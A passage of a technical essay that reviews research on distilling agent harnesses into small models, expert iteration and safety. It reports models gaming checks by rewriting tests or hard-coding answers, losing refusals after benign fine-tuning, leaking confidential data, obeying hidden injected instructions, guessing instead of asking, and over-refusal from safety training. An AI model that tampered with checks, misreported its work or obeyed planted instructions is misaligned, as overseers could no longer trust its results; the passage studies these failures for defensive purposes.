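2. The specialised harness becomes a private guide for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. A tool turns into a recipe for getting the same result with ordinary commands, and a blocking rule turns into a warning.
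3. The small model works through the training tasks again with the minimal harness. Before each response takes effect, the reviewer either passes it or replaces it with the smallest correction that follows the guide. Only the accepted response enters the trace.
4. The small model trains on the accepted responses, from 1,269 traces in all.
5. The developer removes the reviewer, the guide and the specialised harness, and the student works with the minimal harness alone.

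The third step depends on Christiano's premise that the overseer is more capable than the student. When Ye and colleagues had a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, review its own work on the chemistry task, it replaced 66% of the steps and solved 36% of the problems, compared with 48% with the ordinary specialised harness.

### One rule, from code to habit

Many of the spreadsheet tasks include a few cells already filled in as examples. The model is supposed to work out the pattern and fill in the blanks, but it often overwrites the examples. The harness's rule against this changes form three times.

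| Stage | What the rule has become |
|---|---|
| Specialised harness | Code compares the finished workbook with the original, and doesn't let the model finish if an example cell has changed |
| Reviewer's guide | A warning appears if the model tries to finish and its trace contains no such comparison |
| Training trace | The model writes and runs a script that compares the two workbooks and lists any changed cells |
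| Trained student | The model reads the example cells and leaves them alone, in 24 of 26 tasks |

The 26 tasks are those where the untrained model protected the cells only with the specialised harness attached. In the other two, the student doesn't protect the cells, and nothing stops it. Because there are so few tasks, the student's true failure rate on tasks like these could be from about 1% to 25%.

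The reviewer must put the script that compares the workbooks into the student's response instead of comparing them privately, so that both the check and its result appear in the trace. This is a sensible protection against the invented evidence in *Training with Harnesses*, where a student learned to cite past cases it hadn't consulted. The reviewer must also base every factual claim on something the student has seen. The researchers audited 100 of the corrected steps and found no unsupported claims about the task.

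The traces are still misleading because the reviewer writes its corrections in the student's first-person voice, as though the student had caught its own mistake. The checks in the trace did happen, but the student often didn't correct itself. Corrections written this way may teach self-correction well, but they aren't evidence that the small model could already do it.

The $1,000 gate could go through the same process. The code that holds an unapproved payment would instead warn the reviewer that the trace contains no approval. The reviewer would replace the payment with a question to a person, and the student would train on that question. The traces would need to include enough large payments to give the student many such examples.

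### What the student kept

Across the three kinds of task, the small model's success rate averaged 23.3% with the minimal harness and 41.7% with the specialised one. The students, each trained on one kind of task, averaged 44.3% with the minimal harness. Training therefore raised the success rate by 21.0 points, compared with 18.4 for the specialised harness, which gives a retention ratio of 1.1. The usual caution applies to this ratio, because the reviewer was much stronger than the model it corrected.

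Ye and colleagues report an average of 82.3% for the 28 working habits, with a range from 40% to 100%. Their task-by-task results show that recovery of habits doesn't follow task success.

| Task | Retention ratio for task success | Average recovery of habits | Training responses rewritten by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 1.6 | 85% (18 habits) | 54% |
| Using several apps | 1.5 | 58% (4 habits) | 15% |
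| Chemistry | 0.7 | 89% (6 habits) | 88% |

The app student solved more tasks than the model with its harness attached, but it recovered the fewest habits. The chemistry student recovered most of the habits but solved fewer problems. Recovery was highest where the reviewer had rewritten most of the training responses, possibly because habits need many demonstrations, but the three tasks differ in too many ways to establish this.

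The two weakest habits both belong to the app student, which fetched every page of a long list in only 21 of 53 tasks (40%) and read back its changes in 6 of 12. Both habits matter for honesty because a student that has looked at one page of invoices can't truthfully report on all of them, and one that never reads back a payment doesn't know that it went through. The habits with perfect recovery include inspecting a workbook before editing it (32 of 32) and reloading it after saving (17 of 17).

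Training a single student on all three sets of traces worked less well. The retention ratio rose to 2.0 for spreadsheets but fell to 0.6 for the apps and 0.3 for chemistry. A company that wants one model to replace several specialised assistants should therefore test each job separately.

None of the 28 habits involves refusing a request, asking a person for permission, or reporting accurately what the model did, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. The recovery rate also wouldn't show whether training had removed good habits the small model already had.

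### Why traces recorded under the harness failed

A simpler plan would be to run a strong model with the specialised harness, record what it does, and train the small model on these traces. Ye and colleagues tried this on the chemistry task, along with several other sources of traces. Every student model then ran with the minimal harness.

| Source of the training traces | Success rate while recording | Student's success rate |
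|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the minimal harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the specialised harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Small model with the specialised harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Small model with a reviewer but no guide | 44.2% | 11% |
| Small model with a reviewer and the guide | 59.4% | 30% |

The recordings with the highest success rate in this table produced the worst student. It had learned to call the specialised harness's tools and kept calling them after they were removed, often until it ran out of turns. Training the small model on its own recordings from that harness didn't cause a similar drop in its score, but didn't improve it either.

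Traces from GPT-5.6 Sol with the minimal harness don't use the removed tools, but they seldom include recoveries from the mistakes a small model makes. On the app tasks, a student trained on these traces repeated an identical command at least five times in 20.8% of its runs, compared with 1.2% for a student trained on reviewed traces.

The same mismatch could affect a safeguard. If the old invoice traces show the worker submitting each payment to the checker, a student may try to do the same and get an error. It might then stop, ask a person, pay anyway, or report that the payment was checked. Deleting those calls from the traces would prevent the error, but it would also remove every sign that payments need to be checked. The method in *Harness-Zero* would instead replace each call with something the student can still do, such as looking up the supplier's record and comparing the account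 numbers.

### Fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks

Ye and colleagues didn't test whether their students still refused harmful requests, but an earlier study gives some reason for concern. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on demonstrations of harmless agent tasks, three of them on web browsing and all five on writing code that carries out actions. They then gave the models new harmless tasks and a set of harmful ones. Each cell shows the rate before and after training.

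| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
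| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. The models may have become less willing to refuse, or they may have become better at completing tasks in general, including harmful ones. The web results for Qwen2.5-7B mostly fit the second explanation, because the model refused more often after training but failed much less. Of 63 harmful tasks, it originally completed 9, refused 2 and failed at the other 52. After training, it completed 36, refused 8 and failed at 19.

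Llama-3.1-8B became less cautious. On the web tasks, its refusals fell from 20 to 5. On the code tasks, its refusals fell from 15.2% to 2.6% and it completed far more harmful tasks, while its score on harmless work didn't change. Refusals fell in six of the eight comparisons, though only slightly for GPT-4o-mini.

Both explanations are a problem for the invoice company. A student that has become much better at paying invoices will also be better at paying fraudulent ones, so it must be more cautious than the base model to avoid doing more harm. These experiments used ordinary demonstrations, not traces from a decomposed system, but a student distilled from the invoice assistant would train on very similar data.

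*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports the explanation based on skill. It reports that giving agents written instructions for harmless tasks, without training them, raised their success on harmless requests by 10.3 points on average. On harmful requests, actions that broke safety requirements rose by the same amount, with increases for all five models on all three benchmarks.

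### Later tests of the same effect

The closest thing to a replication, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026), used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Dixit trained it on about 1,000 harmless traces of tool use and tested whether it would leak confidential information in a simulated scenario. The model leaked in 4.6% of runs before training. This rose to 15.5% after training on traces written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.0% with traces by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.3% with a public dataset called ToolACE. The model's general knowledge didn't get worse.

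The damage was narrow. The trained models didn't scheme in any of Dixit's scheming tests, and blackmail stayed near zero for models trained on traces that were harmless from the start. The leaking rates come from 1,000 runs of a single prompt, so they are precise for that prompt but give little evidence of how often the models would leak on others.

However, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many harmless datasets and finds that the effect on refusals depends on the type of data. General instruction-following data usually weakened refusals. One such dataset, Alpaca, did so in all 21 training runs across seven chat models, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. Task-specific data mostly changed compliance by only a few points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed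 changed compliance by up to 26 points, so a single before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading.

Even if invoice traces behave like other data for a specific task, the reassuring result for such data concerns only refusals in chat. Gupta and Saha (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave models the same harmful requests with and without tools. A model with tools took a forbidden action on between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat. A student could therefore pass every chat test of refusal and still make a forbidden payment.

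### Restoring refusals

Hahm and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't change the trained weights. Before training on agent tasks, Llama-3.1-8B began every refusal on the web tasks with "I cannot". Training made such openings unlikely, so the researchers added one themselves. Starting every response with "I can't" made the trained web agent refuse all the harmful tasks, but cut its success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%.

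They then searched for a better opening. A language model proposed five candidates in each of 20 rounds, and the researchers scored each one on how often the agent refused harmful tasks and completed harmless ones. The highest-scoring openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 points for web agents and 44.6 points for code agents, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8 points. The results were uneven, and the Llama code agent still refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks.

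The remedy works because training had weakened the link between recognising a harmful task and refusing it, but hadn't erased the model's ability to recognise harm. The trained agents' internal activations still responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". Adding a vector associated with harmful requests to the web agent's activations raised its refusal rate from 0% to 95.9%.

A fixed opening is part of the harness, so the company has to keep it. Some models may need such support even before distillation. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, as plain tool-using agents, never refused the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark. With an added step for thinking about safety and a tool for refusing, both models became much safer, but they also refused 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks, up from none. A developer who recorded traces in that setup and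 then removed the refusal tool could repeat the chemistry failure, because the student might try to refuse by calling a tool that no longer exists.

Safety training can restore a model's caution, but some methods hurt its task performance much more than others. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after training with one such method, AgentAlign, the small model Qwen3-4B's success rate on tasks that need several rounds of tool calls fell from 64% to 17%, because it had learned to avoid using tools.

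Training on the agent's own failures did much better in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026). Compliance with AgentHarm's fraud requests fell from 75.0% to 14.1%, and appropriate refusals rose from 12.5% to 79.7%. In a separate test, attackers hid instructions in the material the agent was working on, as a fraudster might in an email to the invoice assistant. On that test's banking tasks, the trained agent completed 34.4% of the user's requests, up from 9.4%, and the attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time, down from 87.5%.

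## Expert iteration: training only on the runs that succeed

*Harness-Zero* needed a much stronger model to correct the student's work. Expert iteration can work without one, because the student generates its own training data and a check selects which runs to train on. After several rounds, the student's honesty and caution depend heavily on what the check accepts.

### From board games to language models

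Anthony, Tian and Barber developed expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Their program learns through the same kind of loop as AlphaGo Zero. A neural network, the *apprentice*, plays against itself to produce positions. A slow tree search, the *expert*, chooses moves in those positions, and the apprentice learns to predict them. The apprentice then guides the expert's next searches.

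That guidance lets the program improve beyond its first expert. Search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against unguided search, while unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

For a language model, the expert is usually the model itself, given many attempts at each task and a check on the results. The developer samples the attempts, keeps those that pass, trains the model on them, and repeats the process with the new model. Iterated amplification follows a similar loop, but its expert is a person working with copies of the model.

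The method suits games because the check tests for winning, which is the goal. A game of Hex has one winner, determined by the rules, so a strange move that wins is a good move. A check on the invoice assistant might confirm that the right amount reached the supplier. But it wouldn't show whether the worker compared the account numbers, whether its report was true, or whether it should have asked someone first, so a strange run that passes could be a clever shortcut or a serious mistake.

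Keeping only the winner also discards information about uncertainty. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the single move the search chose, and another on the share of simulations the search gave each move. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them. In the simplest language-model version, a run either enters the training set or doesn't, so a payment the model was nearly sure about counts the same as one it almost held back, if both pass.

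### How selection changes a model's behaviour

Suppose the invoice assistant can pass its check by cheating, for example by editing the record that the check reads. Suppose also that cheating attempts pass 90% of the time and honest ones 30%. If 20 of 1,000 attempts cheat and 980 are honest, 18 cheating attempts and 294 honest ones pass, so cheating makes up 18 / 312, or about 6%, of the training data.

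If the new model cheats exactly as often as its training data, the next round starts at 6%. In general, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by the ratio of the two pass rates:

new odds = old odds × (90% / 30%) = old odds × 3

The share of cheating therefore rises from 2% to about 6%, 16% and 36% over three rounds, and would reach 83% after five. Over those three rounds, the pass rate rises from 31% to 51%, even though the honest attempts haven't improved. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think the training was going well.

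The same formula gives the results for other invented behaviours.

| Behaviour | Pass rate with it | Pass rate without it | Share at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 90% | 30% | 2% | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Writing a false report that nobody reads | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Comparing account numbers, which sometimes uses up the time limit | 50% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 41% | 37% |
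| Stopping to ask, which the check scores as a failure | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection doesn't necessarily make a behaviour worse just because the check can't detect it. The share of false reports stays the same because they don't affect whether a run passes. The check can't detect comparing account numbers either, but this becomes less common because it makes a run slightly less likely to finish.

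After one round, the training data contain no examples of asking. If the assistant stops to ask about 10 invoices in 100, the check scores those 10 as failures and they are dropped from the data. The student may still ask sometimes, because the base model did and because the data no longer include the ten difficult invoices. Sampling several attempts per invoice can bring these invoices back with guesses in place of questions. Suppose the assistant asks about one of them in 80% of attempts and guesses in the other 20%, and half of its guesses are right. In ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one lucky guess passes (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The student then learns to guess on an invoice where it should have asked. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, make the same complaint about benchmarks for coding agents, which give a lucky guess the same score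 as a careful question.

These calculations assume that the model reproduces the selected shares exactly, that the pass rates stay fixed, and that the developer keeps every passing run. Keeping only one passing run per task would reduce cheating on easy tasks, where many honest attempts pass, but it wouldn't help on tasks the model can pass only by cheating.

### Small losses over many rounds

Training can also weaken a behaviour that the check doesn't select against. Hahm and colleagues, for example, found that training on harmless agent tasks weakened refusals. If each round removed 3% of the remaining behaviour, about 74% would be left after ten rounds (0.97¹⁰). A 1% loss per round would leave about 90%, and a 10% loss about 35%.

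This calculation assumes that every round removes the same proportion, that no round restores any of it, and that each round starts from the previous round's model. The developer decides whether the last assumption holds. In the basic version of their method, Anthony and colleagues restarted the apprentice's training from scratch each round. Restarting from the base model each round keeps damage from accumulating in the weights, although bad behavior can still carry over through the training data.

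A loss of 3% is also hard to notice. If the model initially asks in 90% of the cases where it should, one round lowers that rate to 87.3%. An evaluator would need roughly 2,000 test cases for each model to detect that difference reliably. Comparing each new model with the original is therefore better than comparing it with the one before it.

There is some evidence that losses do build up. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models over 200 steps of Absolute-Zero training, in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. Every ten steps, they measured how often each model responded safely to harmful requests, and this rate declined gradually for both. The training was reinforcement learning rather than repeated rounds of selection and imitation, and a downward trend doesn't establish a constant percentage loss. But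 the result does count against the possibility that all the damage happens at the start.

Shao and colleagues also tested a computer-use agent that had trained on tasks generated from its own failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. In *SEABench* (2026), self-improving agents finished more tasks than unmodified ones in all but one comparison, but they also failed more safety tests. The benchmark is designed to find such cases, so its failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

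### When 1.2% of the examples cheat

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a few cheating runs get past the filter. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine the given numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the code that tests it, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target, or by rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate calculation determines whether the model solved the original puzzle, so the researchers could count cheating exactly.

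OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a real one. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, including fewer than 200 cheats (about 1.2%). They trained models on these solutions and then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for passing the test and for correct formatting.

Without the first stage, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then put the other six through both stages. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers suggest that earlier training may explain why some models cheated less, but they didn't test this.

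A control run suggests that the 1.2% mattered. When the researchers removed every cheating solution before the first stage and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model honestly solved about 78% of the puzzles, the highest honest score of any condition they compared on this model.

The students almost never cheated after the first stage, distillation, so the simple assumption that a model cheats at the rate found in its training data overestimated cheating at that point. A developer who tested the students then would have had little warning of the cheating that further training would bring out.

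The smaller models' resistance to cheating depended partly on the share of cheats in their training data. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the training set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% at all three levels, though more slowly at 5%. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the solutions were cheats, and at 45% or more at the two higher levels.

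The students also learned a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through rewards alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

Some of this behaviour carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after both stages. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after the first stage and 17% after the second. The models often hard-coded the expected answers, which is a different trick from the one in the puzzles. A language model judged which solutions cheated. It agreed with human annotators fairly well but not perfectly, so the large increases are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

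The obvious precaution for the invoice company is to remove the cheating runs before training, but this requires a more reliable check than the one the runs had to pass. If a careful audit is too expensive to repeat, the company can audit a fixed archive once. It can also look for tampering during later training. In the puzzles, comparing the files before and after a run caught every cheat. Penalising the cheating runs reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, and the model still improved at the real task.

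### Training on honest runs that discuss cheating

Removing every cheating run may not be enough to prevent cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) increased a model's cheating by training it only on honest solutions.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with one incorrect test. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the incorrect one. A system prompt told it to do so if necessary, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, removed any remaining cheats, and inspected the rest by hand, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the system prompt from these examples and trained the model on them.

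On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than it had before training. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training examples, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

Their explanation is that the filter removed cheating code but kept reasoning about cheating. The model mentioned the tests in half of the selected reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered writing a workaround for the incorrect tests before deciding to implement the correct logic first. Such thoughts are a response to an instruction when the system prompt is present, but the student is trained without that prompt, so it learns to bring them up unprompted and sometimes acts on them.

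Tests on other models partly support this. The same 146 examples also increased cheating in GPT-4o, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini can detect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training. The honest endings may have affected them more than the extra thoughts about cheating. Every model still cheated more after training on examples without the system prompt than on examples with it.

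The most direct test would be to train on the code without the reasoning, which should remove most of the increase if the explanation is right. Several commenters asked for this experiment, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable, but the post doesn't include it. The researchers found the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

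The method is a form of context distillation, which the invoice company might well use. Suppose the worker's prompt stresses that managers want every invoice cleared by Friday. In one run, the worker considers skipping the supplier lookup to save time but does the lookup anyway, so the run passes every check of its actions. If the company removes the prompt and trains on the run, the student may learn to consider skipping lookups even without a deadline. The company could reduce this risk by using the same prompt for collection and training, or by rejecting runs whose reasoning contains such plans. ThinkSafe shows that the same process can also be beneficial, since it trained a student on refusals after removing the instruction to refuse.

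Azarbal and Gillioz later contributed to work on *inoculation prompting*, which reverses their original procedure. The developer tells the model to cheat during training, so that it associates cheating with the instruction, and removes the instruction before using the model. When Khalifa and colleagues tried this on their puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly all the time with the instruction and almost never without it. But inoculation prompting held back honest performance early in training, and filtering out the cheats beforehand gave better results.

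### Selecting for honesty

Selection can increase honesty as well as cheating, depending on which the check rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this for admissions of ignorance. They used reinforcement learning rather than expert iteration, but both methods make rewarded behaviour more common.

Ordinary training on mathematics problems rewards only correct answers, so "I don't know" never earns a reward. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct admitted ignorance on 8% of one set of unanswerable problems, down from 30%. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, such as ones missing an essential number, and rewarded only "I don't know" on these. The table compares ordinary training with the new mixture.

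| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance, unanswerable mathematics | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Admits ignorance, unanswerable factual questions | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Correct, school mathematics | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Correct, competition mathematics (AMC 2023) | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

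The factual questions tested generalisation, since the models had trained only on mathematics. The models scored very well, but every factual question was unanswerable, so a model that said "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. Answerable factual questions are needed to tell whether the models had learned the limits of their knowledge or only to give that answer whenever a question wasn't mathematical. They had not learned to give it to every question, because they still solved most of the answerable mathematics problems they had solved before.

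The smallest model learned very little from the 10% mixture but did learn from a 30% mixture. Selection can only strengthen a behaviour the model sometimes produces, so a model that rarely admits ignorance may need more chances to do it. Even when a model does admit ignorance, "I don't know" isn't very helpful to a person who has to fix the problem. The training data for *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore pair each refusal to guess with a clarifying question or a statement of what is missing. For the invoice assistant, that might be a note that the purchase order has no price.

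### Selecting for questions and refusals

Recent agents still seldom ask for missing information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Only 24% of the agents' questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already specified.

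Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions. Their tasks involve software engineering and database queries, and each has three to five gaps, such as an undefined threshold, that an agent discovers only as it works. A simulated person answers any question about one of these gaps, and the agent then continues. This fixes the problem in the invoice calculation, where asking ended the run and counted as a failure.

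During training, the model earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Qwen3-32B learned to ask more relevant questions, found more of the gaps, and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa, though training on the same kind of task helped more.

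Transfer between two such different jobs is encouraging evidence that the model learned to notice gaps in general. But the test had only 30 held-out tasks for each job, and in all of them the agent needed the missing fact to succeed. An invoice for $1,200 may contain every fact the student needs and still require someone's approval. A student could become very good at asking for missing purchase orders without becoming any more likely to ask for that approval.

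However, rewarding refusals can make the student refuse too much. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports this trade-off in agents that learn from their own experience. The agents became less safe even when the experience was harmless. Adding examples of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but led them to refuse harmless tasks.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* addresses this by scoring several qualities separately, in a loop close to expert iteration. The model attempts a set of tasks and proposes several corrections for each failed run. Where possible, the researchers reset the environment, execute each correction, and score it for security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusals, and valid use of tools. They discard any correction that falls below a minimum on the last three. For instance, a correction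 that refuses to pay anyone would be perfectly secure but fail on usefulness.

Next, they discard any correction if another does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. They train the model on a selection of the remaining corrections, then apply reinforcement learning with the same scores. After two rounds, they test the models on held-out tasks.

| Model | Hidden instructions that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed |
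|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 88.4% → 71.8% | 7.1% → 20.3% | 84.4% → 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% → 54.0% | 13.2% → 39.2% | 71.9% → 12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% → 38.4% | 22.6% → 56.6% | 62.5% → 9.4% |

Caution and usefulness both improved at every model size. A check that scored only one of them would be unlikely to ensure that. The test tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks, so the results only show that the models generalise to new cases of familiar dangers. Even the largest model followed more than a third of the hidden instructions. An invoice assistant with that weakness would need its gate and a separate checker as much as before.

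## When the teacher has information the student lacks

The student can learn to make claims it has no grounds for, even from a run that passes every check, contains no cheating and ends in a true report. This happens when the system wrote the report using information the student won't have.

Suppose 70% of suppliers' requests to change a bank account are genuine, and nothing in the emails shows which. The old invoice assistant looks up each supplier's record, so it has grounds to write either "account confirmed" or "account not confirmed". A student that has only the email should say the account is probably genuine. If it copies the assistant's wording perfectly, it will instead write "account confirmed" 70% of the time and "account not confirmed" 30% of the time, more or less at random. Each report will sound certain, but 30% of the accounts it confirms will be false. If the developer trained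 it only on runs that ended in a payment, the student will confirm every account.

Researchers use the term *privileged information* for information that the teacher has during training but the student lacks when it is used. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) contrasts training with such a teacher with ordinary distillation from a stronger model, where teacher and student read the same input. *DOPD* (2026) warns that a teacher's apparent advantage may come from the extra information, not from an ability the student could learn. A stronger teacher can also have facts in its weights that the student lacks. This may partly explain why the distilled models in Kini and colleagues' tests so seldom declined questions about recent events.

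*One Symptom, Three Levers* borrows a rule from robotics that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student can work it out from what it perceives in use. In a driving experiment, an agent that saw the exact layout of the scene successfully taught an agent that had only a camera, because the camera image showed what the teacher knew. A student that processes invoices and can still look up suppliers is in a similar position, provided its training traces include the lookup.

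### Confidence copied from a better-informed teacher

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested calibration after on-policy distillation. Their teacher and student were the same model, but the teacher also received help, such as a worked demonstration. The student had to end each answer with a confidence score. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with a training method called SDFT, and with the remedy they propose.

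| Test | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Before training | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 points |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 |
| | SDFT with remedy | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 |
| Tool use | Before training | 64.7% | 97.1% | +32.4 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | +32.0 |
| | SDFT with remedy | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, distillation raised stated confidence in all eight combinations of model, task and training method, but accuracy rose by more, so the difference between them shrank every time. These figures don't quite support their claim that distillation made overconfidence worse. The students were still badly overconfident, and in some cases their confidence scores became less informative. On the tool-use test, Qwen3-8B originally gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one in 39.6%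 of comparisons. After SDFT, it did so in only 8.5%, because it was almost completely confident in every answer. With SDFT, this measure fell in two of the four combinations of model and task and rose in the other two.

More training of the same kind can't close the information gap. For the account changes, the assistant's confidence that an account is genuine is either 1 or 0, and the student's best estimate from the email is always 0.7. The average squared error of that estimate is

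0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the teacher's extra information helps predict whether an answer is right, no function of the student's input can reproduce the teacher's confidence exactly. The smallest possible error is the variance that remains in the teacher's confidence once the student's input is fixed.

Their remedy is to base the confidence score on the student's own record. The student attempts each training question several times without help, and the share of correct attempts replaces the confidence score in both the student's answer and the teacher's material. The student still learns how to answer from the better-informed teacher. Eight attempts per question were enough, and the method didn't reduce accuracy, although the student became underconfident on the science questions. The invoice company could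 do the same with old invoices whose outcomes it now knows. If the student judges an invoice correctly in five of eight attempts without the supplier's record, it should learn to report a confidence of about 63%.

### How a visible solution removes doubt from the reasoning

Privileged information can also change the reasoning that comes before an answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in mathematics, where the teacher sees a problem x and a correct solution c, while the student writes its response after seeing only x. The training loss is essentially that of on-policy context distillation, except that c is the solution to one problem instead of a general instruction. A student can learn an instruction such as "ask before paying more than $1,000" and apply it to every invoice, but it can't learn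 the solution to a problem it hasn't seen yet.

Before training anything, Kim and colleagues measured how the extra information changed the model's writing. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with four levels of help on 100 problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
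|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response it had written while looking at the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The paper ranks the levels by how much the extra material reduces uncertainty about the correct response, or I(y\*; c | x) = H(y\* | x) − H(y\* | x, c). Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, y\* is an ideal correct response, c is the extra material, and x is the input. The count of doubt words fell from 182.5 to 8.8, mostly because responses became shorter. The rate per 1,000 tokens, calculated here from the paper's figures, fell by about two thirds.

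Next, they trained the same model on either 800 correct responses written without help or 800 written with the full solution in view.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided responses | Trained on responses written with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
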